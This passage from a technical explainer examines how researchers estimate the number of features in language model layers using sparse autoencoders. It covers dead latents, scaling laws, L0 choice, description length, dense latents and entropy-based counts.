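By the rule from the synthetic data, the many dead latents in the second row would mean that the layer has fewer than 4.2 million features. But when Templeton and colleagues made the dictionary eight times larger, the number of alive latents more than quadrupled. If the layer had run out of features at around three million, the number of alive latents should have leveled off, unless the extra ones were only splitting features already found. Some were (one latent for San Francisco became eleven narrower ones), but others responded to concepts the smallest dictionary had missed. For example, a group of latents for earthquakes appeared in the two larger dictionaries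 and had no counterpart in the smallest.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their dictionaries covered concepts that the model can clearly recall. They gave the model a prompt naming the concept, took the five latents that were most active on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A human rater then judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

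A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. They point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The missing boroughs are therefore good evidence that the dictionary lacks specific latents, but weaker evidence that the layer has a separate feature for every borough.

Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often it occurred in the training data. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each dictionary, they found the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, or about one occurrence in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with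 12 million alive latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

This rule gives a way to extrapolate. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, we set

1/1,000,000,000 = 1/(number of alive latents),

which gives about a billion alive latents, or 85 times as many as in the largest dictionary. If 65% of latents were dead again, the full dictionary would need 2.9 billion. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that if an SAE must encounter each feature a fixed number of times, the amount of training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Since the cost is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, both would grow 85-fold and the cost would rise about 7,000-fold.

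The billion is the number of alive latents needed to reach concepts of one particular rarity, not an estimate of how many features the layer has. Concepts that occur once in 10 billion tokens would need 10 times as many latents. Estimating the total would require knowing how rare the rarest feature is, which the rule doesn't provide. The rule also comes from concepts with one-word names, and the extrapolation goes almost two orders of magnitude beyond the data.

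Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, and they didn't derive one from this rule. They weren't sure that getting all the features was "even the right frame", and they thought finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model itself.

### Why alive latents are not a count of features

The 12 million alive latents are not a reliable minimum for the number of features. One reason is that the number of alive latents depends on how the researchers trained the SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They used the same definition of "dead" as Templeton and colleagues, but only 7% of their latents were dead. That left about 15 million alive, more than in the dictionary of 34 million. The two models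 differ, so we can't conclude from this which has more features, but the comparison shows how much the dead share can vary.

A latent can die for reasons unrelated to a shortage of features. If it is inactive on every input, standard SAE training gives it no signal to change, so it stays inactive. In 2024, a team at Anthropic wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the sparsity penalty caused latents to die before they found a useful direction. To prevent latents from dying, Gao and colleagues set each latent's encoder weights equal to its decoder direction at the start of training and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of their latents died.

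The number also depends on the length of the test, which was 10 million tokens for both teams. A perfect latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have only about a 1% chance of activating during the test, so it would almost always count as dead. This could already matter for the dictionary of 34 million latents. Its frequency threshold was about one in 12 million tokens, and a latent that activates that rarely has a 43% chance of never activating during the test.

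A low number of dead latents also doesn't mean that the live ones are correct. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, treats dead latents as a sign of problems in training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) found that one method tested on this benchmark left only two latents dead but recovered the known features less accurately than another. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but this describes how crowded the synthetic space is, not how many features Gemma has.

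### A scaling law with a floor

Another approach is to ignore individual latents and look at how the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues did this for the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In their SAEs, only the k most active latents stay on and all others are set to zero. This fixes the sparsity in advance and leaves the reconstruction error as the only quantity to minimize. They fitted the error, as a share of the variance, with the formula

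L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

At k = 32, ln k is 3.466, and the formula simplifies to

L(n, 32) = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second is a constant floor.

| Latents | Shrinking term | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.158 | 0.199 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.101 | 0.199 | 0.30 |
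| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 0.017 | 0.199 | 0.22 |

Nothing in the formula corresponds to N. If the SAE ran out of features at some size, the error curve would bend there and then stay flat, but a power law has no such bend. Halving the shrinking term always takes about 71 times as many latents, whether we start from a thousand or a trillion. The error approaches its floor of 0.199 but doesn't reach it at any finite number of latents.

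The floor varies with k, from 0.22 at k = 8 to 0.18 at k = 128 according to the formula, so it isn't a fixed property of the layer either. Gao and colleagues included it because it made the fit substantially better, although they didn't at first see why there should be one. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, and that the error from this noise would shrink so slowly as the dictionary grew that it would look constant.

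The floor also can't hold for dictionaries of unlimited size. As Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a latent for every direction, and we would learn nothing about the layer's structure. Similarly, a drop in error doesn't prove that the new latents represent new features, because a larger dictionary offers more combinations of latents to choose from. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 520 bits with a million latents and 650 bits with 16 million, so the larger SAE can describe each vector in more detail whatever its latents mean.

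### Plateaus caused by too little training

If error curves did flatten, the cause might be the training data rather than the number of features. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents. The table gives the highest share of variance that each dictionary size explained for a given amount of training.

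| Training tokens | 16,000 latents | 32,000 latents | 64,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 63.9% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| 640 million | 65.2% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.28 billion | 65.3% | 68.1% | 70.3% | 72.0% |

Going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents gained only 0.4 percentage points with 128 million training tokens, but 2.2 points with 10 times as much training. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the layer has around 32,000 features.

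Koriagin and colleagues also varied how many of the training vectors were distinct rather than repeats. At the largest budget, the number of distinct vectors needed to come within half a percentage point of the best result doubled with each doubling of the dictionary, from 20 million for 16,000 latents to 160 million for 128,000. Extra passes over a small sample couldn't compensate, because an SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its data. The requirement is about 1,250 distinct vectors per latent, which supports Templeton and colleagues' assumption that data must grow in proportion to the number of features. At the same ratio, a billion latents would need 1.25 trillion distinct vectors.

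Their fitted law has the same general form as that of Gao and colleagues, with an added term for limited data. With unlimited data, the error would be

0.240 + 0.328 D^(−0.486),

where D is the number of latents in thousands. The floor is similar to Gao and colleagues' 0.199 at the same k, but the exponent is three times as large. For a million latents, this formula gives an error only 0.011 above its floor, whereas Gao and colleagues' gives 0.158. The first would suggest that a dictionary of a million latents is nearly complete, and the second that it is far from it. The models and layers differ, and Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE only once and tested sizes spanning just a factor of eight. A million latents is well outside that range, so their floor is better read as a way of fitting the data than as a forecast.

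Larger models seem to need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and found that, at k = 32, the larger ones needed more latents to reach the same error. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) ran another test in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They taught four language models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the latents most specific to one author, aiming to damage the model's knowledge of that author more than of the others. In GPT-2 Large, increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 64,000 latents raised the ratio of intended to unintended damage from 1.1 to 5.5. In GPT-2 Small, the ratio fell slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0.

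The experiment doesn't show how many features GPT-2 Small has in total, although the model might seem to have run out by 4,000 latents. The test covers only facts about 19 invented authors, and in this model nearly the same latents were active for the chosen author as for the others at every dictionary size. Hatua and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries help only if the model has separate structure to find.

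### How latents can pile up on a few features

A theoretical model helps to explain where the power laws might come from. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the training of an SAE as a problem of allocation, in which n latents have to be divided among the features. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

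p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …,

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on feature i. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features never overlap. The researchers acknowledge that neither is true of real SAEs.

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, so one latent represents it completely. The best dictionary of n latents then has one for each of the n most common features, which matches Templeton and colleagues' finding that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as a power law, n^(−α).

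This case also shows how a fitted floor can hide the number of features. Suppose N is finite. The features that the SAE has missed, from number n + 1 to number N, contribute a loss proportional to

n^(−α) − N^(−α).

The second part doesn't depend on n, so a curve fit merges it with the floor. Suppose Gao and colleagues' curve at k = 32 arose this way. If the layer had a billion features, the error would follow the curve down to 0.25 at a billion latents and then stay there. If it had a trillion, the error would continue down to 0.22. The two curves would be identical up to 16 million latents, where the measurements stop.

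The picture changes if some features have several dimensions, like the circle formed by the days of the week. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to dozens, because each latent could cover a narrower arc. Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as nᵢ^(−β). At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another no longer lowers the total loss, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). There are then two regimes:

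- If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to n, and the loss falls as n^(−α).
- If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as n^(−β). The most common features keep absorbing latents without limit, and the number of features found per latent tends to zero.

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was curved and all the others were either on or off. With 100 million latents, the SAE found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents represented the curved one. The loss follows a smooth power law in both regimes, so the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell whether new latents represent new features.

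The evidence on whether this happens in practice is mixed. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem, and the higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider this case more realistic and think it is probably the strongest argument that real SAEs are not affected.

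Their estimate of α is less secure. In two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, latent frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, their model defines the exponent as −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies, especially if latents are piling up.

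If thousands of latents did share one low-dimensional feature, many of them should point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma SAEs. In one Gemma SAE, between 10 and 100 latents had an overlap of more than 0.97 with their nearest neighbor, but every one of those neighbors was dead. An SAE trained on an image model had many more close pairs, though these may simply be duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs in use today are losing latents in this way.

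## The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity

The scaling curves in the previous section mostly hold L0 fixed and vary the dictionary size. Researchers also train SAEs with a fixed dictionary size at many values of L0 and record the lowest reconstruction error they can reach at each value. The resulting curve is the *frontier* between reconstruction and sparsity. Error falls as L0 rises, because an SAE that can combine more latents reconstructs more of each vector.

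The SAEs of Gao and colleagues make the curve easy to trace because the researcher sets L0 directly. With a sparsity penalty, the effect of the penalty's weight λ on L0 is nonlinear and varies from model to model. *SynthSAEBench* therefore includes a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

### What the frontier measures

Each point on the frontier gives the number of active latents per input (L0) needed to reach a certain error. For a dictionary of 16 million latents, the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives errors of 41%, 30% and 23% at L0 values of 8, 32 and 128. Because the error keeps falling as L0 rises, the curve doesn't identify one L0 as the number of active features. The L0 needed to reach a given error also depends on the dictionary's size. By the same law, a dictionary of 1 million latents needs an L0 of about 83 to match the error that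 the larger dictionary reaches at 32.

The frontier therefore estimates how many features are active at once for a chosen error and dictionary size, not how many exist. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats the frontier in terms of rate–distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. The number of active latents measures the size of the compressed message, and the squared error measures the loss of quality. The message size doesn't include the dictionary, however large it is.

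SAEs at nearly the same point on the frontier can also use very different shares of their dictionaries. In *ClasSAE* (2026), two types of SAE with an L0 of about 380 explained 97.3% and 97.0% of the variance, but 71% of the latents in the first were active on at least one validation sample, compared with 46% in the second.

The number of features active at once still matters for the total because the capacity bounds depend on it. In the sparse-recovery formula given earlier, with d = 4096 and the constant omitted, raising the number of active features from 100 to 200 lowers the possible total from 6 × 10¹⁹ to about 1.6 × 10¹¹.

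### Why a better frontier can mean a worse dictionary

Suppose a layer has two features, in perpendicular directions and with varying strengths. The true dictionary has two latents, and both are active whenever both features occur. Another dictionary has 100 latents, spaced evenly over the quarter circle between the two directions. One of them always points in nearly the same direction as the activation vector, so a single active latent leaves less than 0.01% of the vector's squared length unexplained. This dictionary is sparser and almost as accurate, but each latent represents a particular ratio of the two strengths, and there are 50 times as many latents as features.

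In the limiting case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly with one active latent but is uninformative. Nobody will reach this limit in a large model. If activation vectors pointed evenly in all directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, keeping the error to 10% with one active latent would take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ latents. But favoring fewer active latents and a larger dictionary moves an SAE toward this limit.

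Perfect reconstruction doesn't identify the features, even in a small dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for vectors that all lie along one line, v. Suppose two latents are tilted away from v by the same angle on opposite sides. When they are equally active, their sideways parts cancel and their sum lies along v. Two more latents, pointing the opposite way, represent the negative values. The dictionary therefore uses four latents, two active at a time, to represent a single line. Tilting the latents toward a different direction perpendicular to v gives another dictionary that reconstructs the vectors equally well, and if the angle is large, the directions in the two dictionaries barely overlap.

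Trained SAEs show a related problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs like those of Gao and colleagues explained more variance than the paper's alternative at the same L0, but had some near-duplicate latents, with overlaps of up to about 0.99. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends separate measures of reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish meanings, and the effect on the model's predictions.

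### Choosing a dictionary by description length

One way to rule out the degenerate dictionaries is to charge for their size. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use the minimum description length principle, which favors the explanation that takes the fewest bits to send. The sender transmits the decoder once and then the active latents for each activation vector. Each active latent needs B bits for its strength and log₂ n bits to say which of the n latents it is, so one vector takes at most about

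L0 × (B + log₂ n) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a published SAE for GPT-2, a model of width 768, with 7 bits per number. They compare it with two extremes:

| Method | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents and L0 of 65 | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 |
| Sending the activation vector itself | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 7 + log₂(50,257¹²⁸) | 2,006 |

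For the last row, the paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them. The SAE uses the fewest bits either way, but the comparison favors it because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods are lossless.

These figures don't include the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take 134 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the vectors directly, so it takes about 34,000 tokens to save as many bits as the dictionary uses. The dictionary in the last row would need about 10⁶⁰² directions, so the savings could never make up for its size.

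By the same formula, doubling the dictionary to 50,000 latents adds one bit for each active latent, so the code becomes shorter only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or less at the same error. The larger dictionary also takes another 134 million bits to send, but this number doesn't grow with the data, and Ayonrinde and colleagues note that with enough data the code makes up most of the total length. The best dictionary size can therefore depend on how much data there is to send.

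Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes to the same reconstruction error and computed the description length of each. Small dictionaries with a high L0 learned fragments of digits, and large ones with a low L0 nearly memorized whole digits. A dictionary in between had the shortest description length, and its latents looked like pen strokes. The paper shows the size of this dictionary only on a plot, and it doesn't apply the selection procedure to a language model.

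Even when it works, description length can favor more or fewer latents than there are features. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents for A alone, B alone and both together. A latent active with probability p takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Inputs with both A and B | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | L0 = 0.20, 0.938 bits | L0 = 0.19, 0.954 bits |
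| 5% (correlated) | L0 = 0.20, 0.938 bits | L0 = 0.15, 0.859 bits |

Minimizing L0 always favors three latents. Minimizing description length favors two when the features are independent and three when they often occur together, so it prevents some feature splitting but not all.

Later work has changed what counts toward the description length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the training loss for using a dictionary direction at all. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on and off together. For the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. If features come in blocks like these, counting single latents would overestimate the number of features.

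The method also requires the researcher to first choose an acceptable error, which the theory doesn't specify. All the SAEs compared must then have nearly the same error. Since L0 strongly affects the error, the method can't select L0 for a given dictionary size.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that each dictionary has a correct L0 and that we can't find it from the frontier. They generated synthetic data from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between features and an average of 11 active at once. They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

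With L0 limited to 5, the trained SAE, which had learned mixtures of the true features, had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that the researchers built from the true features themselves. Someone who compared the two by their sparsity-reconstruction frontiers would therefore have chosen the SAE with the mixtures over the correct one.

In an example from their proof, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both features have strength 1, and only one latent may be active per input. If the latents match the features, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first latent instead points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2, the squared error is 0.308 when feature 1 occurs alone and 0.077 when both occur, and the average falls to 0.4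 × (0.308 + 0.077) = 0.154. Training therefore pushes the SAE toward this mixture even if it starts from the correct dictionary.

The true L0 of a real layer is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for evidence that latents were mixing features. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap more. In the synthetic data, the average overlap between latents, ignoring sign, was lowest at the true L0.

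Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near this point did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks that test how well a few latents can predict a label. Most of the published SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which would mean that many of their latents are mixtures.

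The figure of 200 is approximate. For one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0 above 200, and the researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low. At another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. A method in *ClasSAE* that sets L0 automatically settled at about 1,184 on data where the researchers had set the other SAEs to about 380.

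The correct L0 also depends on the dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. An L0 of 200 for 32,768 latents therefore estimates only how many of the features that such a dictionary can hold are active at once. If the layer has many more features, the total number active at once would be higher.

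### Measuring sparsity without counting every latent

L0 gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strong one. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a measure that would discount weak activations. They used sparse coding, which finds a dictionary and the best coefficients for each vector by direct optimization, without an encoder. They compared four measures:

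- **Nonzero entries** is the average number of nonzero coefficients, the equivalent of L0.
- **Final loss** is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. It changes if all the activations are rescaled, so it can't be compared across layers or models.
- **Average coefficient norm** is the average sum of the coefficients divided by the average largest coefficient.
- **Normalized loss** is the final loss divided by λ times the average largest coefficient. It equals the average coefficient norm when reconstruction is perfect, and otherwise adds a penalty for the error.

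Suppose an input has two coefficients of 1 and 0.9, and five more of 0.02 each. Seven coefficients are nonzero, but their L1 norm is 2.0, equal to the number of strongly active features.

Deng and colleagues tested the measures on synthetic data with a known number of active features. Counting nonzero entries overestimated this number. The coefficient norm and normalized loss were close to the true number when it was below about 20, but leveled off as it rose further. Both clearly separated three sparse datasets from three that weren't sparse. The results changed little with the amount of noise, the dictionary size or the number of features. However, Deng and colleagues warn that the measures may become less accurate when features greatly outnumber dimensions, as they would under strong superposition, because sums of so many features start to look like random Gaussian data.

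They applied the normalized loss to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of three families of language models: BERT, TinyStories, and GPT-Neo and GPT-2. All the embeddings were much sparser than Gaussian data, and their values on this measure were in the range where it had been accurate. Wider embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the width. BERT's embeddings were slightly sparser than those of TinyStories. In four small BERT models, every layer was sparse. The embeddings were the sparsest, and the final layers were sparser than the middle ones.

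This is good evidence that activations have sparse structure, but the size of the numbers is less informative. Because the measure levels off, it could not have detected 200 active features. It also gives less weight to weak features, so it should be lower than L0.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to explain

Choosing L0 and the dictionary size still leaves some reconstruction error. If this error consisted entirely of features that the SAE hadn't learned, it would show how incomplete the dictionary was. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose that it has three parts:

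error = unlearned features + dense structure + introduced error.

*Dense structure* is anything in the activations that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or nonlinear features. *Introduced error* is error the SAE adds when it gets the direction or strength of a learned feature wrong.

To separate the parts, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation vector. They reasoned that a linear map can predict unlearned features and dense structure because both are part of the activation vector. The SAE's own mistakes depend on its nonlinear encoder, so they should remain in the unpredicted part of the error. Across SAEs of different sizes and L0 values for two Gemma 2 models, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error.

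In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total error as

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317),

and the unpredictable part as a constant 0.122. They attribute the shrinking term to unlearned features, and the difference between 0.186 and 0.122 to dense structure. The fit gives the following shares of the variance:

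| Part of the error | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned features | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Dense structure | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Introduced error | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total | 31.1% | 21.9% |

On this account, two-thirds of the floor comes from the SAE's own mistakes, so an estimate of the number of missing features based on the remaining error would be much too high. Other tests give the split some support. An SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part. The first SAE's latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

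However, the linear map isolates the introduced error exactly only if the unlearned features and dense structure lie in a subspace perpendicular to all the learned features. Otherwise, part of them ends up in the unpredictable error, and 12.2% is only an upper limit on the introduced error. Superposition makes this condition hard to meet. Gemma's layers have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, and if 16,000 learned directions span the whole space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them.

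Engels and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the data, so that the true features were the SAE's own latents. They then added noise to the data to imitate dense structure, and noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The method's estimates of these two parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90, respectively, with the noise added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, with 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at once. Even without noise, the part that was supposed to be constant varied with the number of features learned. Whether the split is right for a language model depends on which of these two kinds of data its activations resemble more.

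The estimate of dense structure also changed when Engels and colleagues kept the decoders but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. The total floor fell to 0.136 and the unpredictable part to 0.117, which leaves 1.9% for dense structure instead of 6.4%. Much of what looked dense was therefore probably error from the encoder.

### How dense structure distorts the count

Better evidence of dense structure comes from latents that are active unusually often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these were a side effect of training, they removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of one Gemma 2 2B layer and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser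 latents didn't have this effect.

Some of the dense latents track information relevant to nearly every token, such as its position in the sentence. Others affect the model's confidence in its prediction or make words beginning with a certain letter more likely. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Dense structure can distort sparsity-based counts. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent's activation can't be negative and the SAE needs two latents to cover one line. Counting latents then gives two for a single dimension of variation. If the dense structure fills a space of several dimensions, the latents may span that space without matching the directions the model uses, so even a corrected count would measure dimensions rather than features. An SAE trained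 to be sparse may also leave out dense structure, and the count would then miss it.

Description length has a similar bias. Encoding a number that is always present requires only the bits for its value, which is 7 in the GPT-2 example. The SAE formula adds another 14.6 bits each time to identify the latent, so it makes the description of dense structure about three times as long as necessary. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a separate low-dimensional channel for dense information.

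Even a few dense latents can change a capacity estimate that depends on L0. At the layer where Sun and colleagues looked for latents tied to initial letters, they found 21 dense ones, which were 20% of the layer's dense latents, implying about 105 in total. Since each is active on more than 10% of tokens, together they add at least 10 to L0. With 30 active features, Vompa's formula guarantees room for 130,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. If 10 of the 30 are dense and have their own perpendicular dimensions, only the 20 sparse features interfere with one another, and the guarantee rises to more than 600 million.

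## The effective number of features, measured by entropy

A plain count of alive latents gives the same weight to a latent active once in 10 million tokens as to one active on every tenth token. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposed a count that gives less weight to rare and weak latents. It needs only an SAE's activations on a sample of inputs and produces one number per layer, so layers are easy to compare.

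### From activation shares to an effective number

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run a sample of inputs through the network and the SAE, and add up each latent's activation over the whole sample.
2. Divide each latent's sum by the total for all latents. The result is its share, pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).
4. Take the exponential, F = e^H. This is the effective number of features.
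5. Divide by the layer's width to get ψ = F/d. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a ψ above 1.

If four latents have equal shares of 0.25, H is ln 4 and F is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94 and F is about 2.6. F is always between 1 and the number of active latents, and it reaches the upper limit only when all the shares are equal.

The shares depend on how strongly a latent is active as well as how often. Bereska and colleagues justify this by treating total activation as a limited resource. The sparsity penalty grows with every unit of activation, so a latent should be strongly active only if it contributes a lot to the reconstruction. In their derivation, a latent's activation equals its contribution divided by the penalty weight λ. But differentiating the loss shows that, for a latent whose direction has length 1, the best activation is whatever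 the other latents leave unexplained along that direction, minus λ/2.

The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose a larger fraction of their activation. Suppose two perpendicular features are always active, with strengths 1 and 0.2. Without a penalty, F is 1.57. With λ = 0.2, the activations shrink to 0.9 and 0.1, and F falls to 1.38. F changes with λ here even though the SAE has learned exactly the right features.

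### Hill numbers and the participation ratio

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. A forest with four species has less diversity if 70% of the trees belong to one of them. The *Hill numbers* are a family of counts that handle this with an adjustable order, q:

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)).

Hill numbers of higher order q give rare species less weight. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is e^H, so F is the Hill number of order 1.

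| Order | What it computes | Four equal shares | Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of types present | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | exponential of the entropy | 4 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1 / (sum of squared shares) | 4 | 1.92 |

The Hill number of order 2 has the same form as the *participation ratio*, which neuroscientists use to measure how many dimensions a population of neurons occupies. They usually apply it to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along perpendicular directions, and divide the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that the ratio equals n if n of the variances are equal and the rest are zero. If one of those n variances shrinks slightly, the ratio falls slightly below n. Researchers also apply the entropy formula to the eigenvalues,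 and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that this version is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small variances.

Neither version can exceed d when applied to activation vectors, so they can't detect superposition. Bereska and colleagues tried the covariance between latents instead, but gave it up because they believed that its rank was also limited to d. That limit holds for linear functions of the activation vector, but latents pass through a ReLU. For example, two latents can compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) from a single number x, and their covariance matrix generally has rank 2. The eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix might therefore be more useful than the paper suggests.

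### Tests on networks with known structure

Bereska and colleagues first tested F on 100 toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. Each model compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, and the probability that a feature was zero ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% across the models. They trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors from each model. The resulting ψ had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value computed from the model's weights. A simpler measure, based on the squared size of the weights, failed when applied to the SAEs, giving between 0.1 and 0.7 features per neuron where the reference values were between 1 and 4.

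The correlation is good evidence that F can rank small networks by how much superposition they have. It is weaker evidence that F has the right size, since an estimate that was always half the true value would still have a correlation of 1 with it. The correlation weakened when the penalty was extreme and when the dictionary was too small or very large.

In a second test, Bereska and colleagues checked whether F depends on dictionary size. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. Each input contained three groups of four bits and a marker for one group, and the network had to determine whether that group had an odd number of ones. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents. When λ was 0.1 or 1, F leveled off as the dictionary grew. When λ was 0.01, F kept growing at every size tested, and when λ was 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

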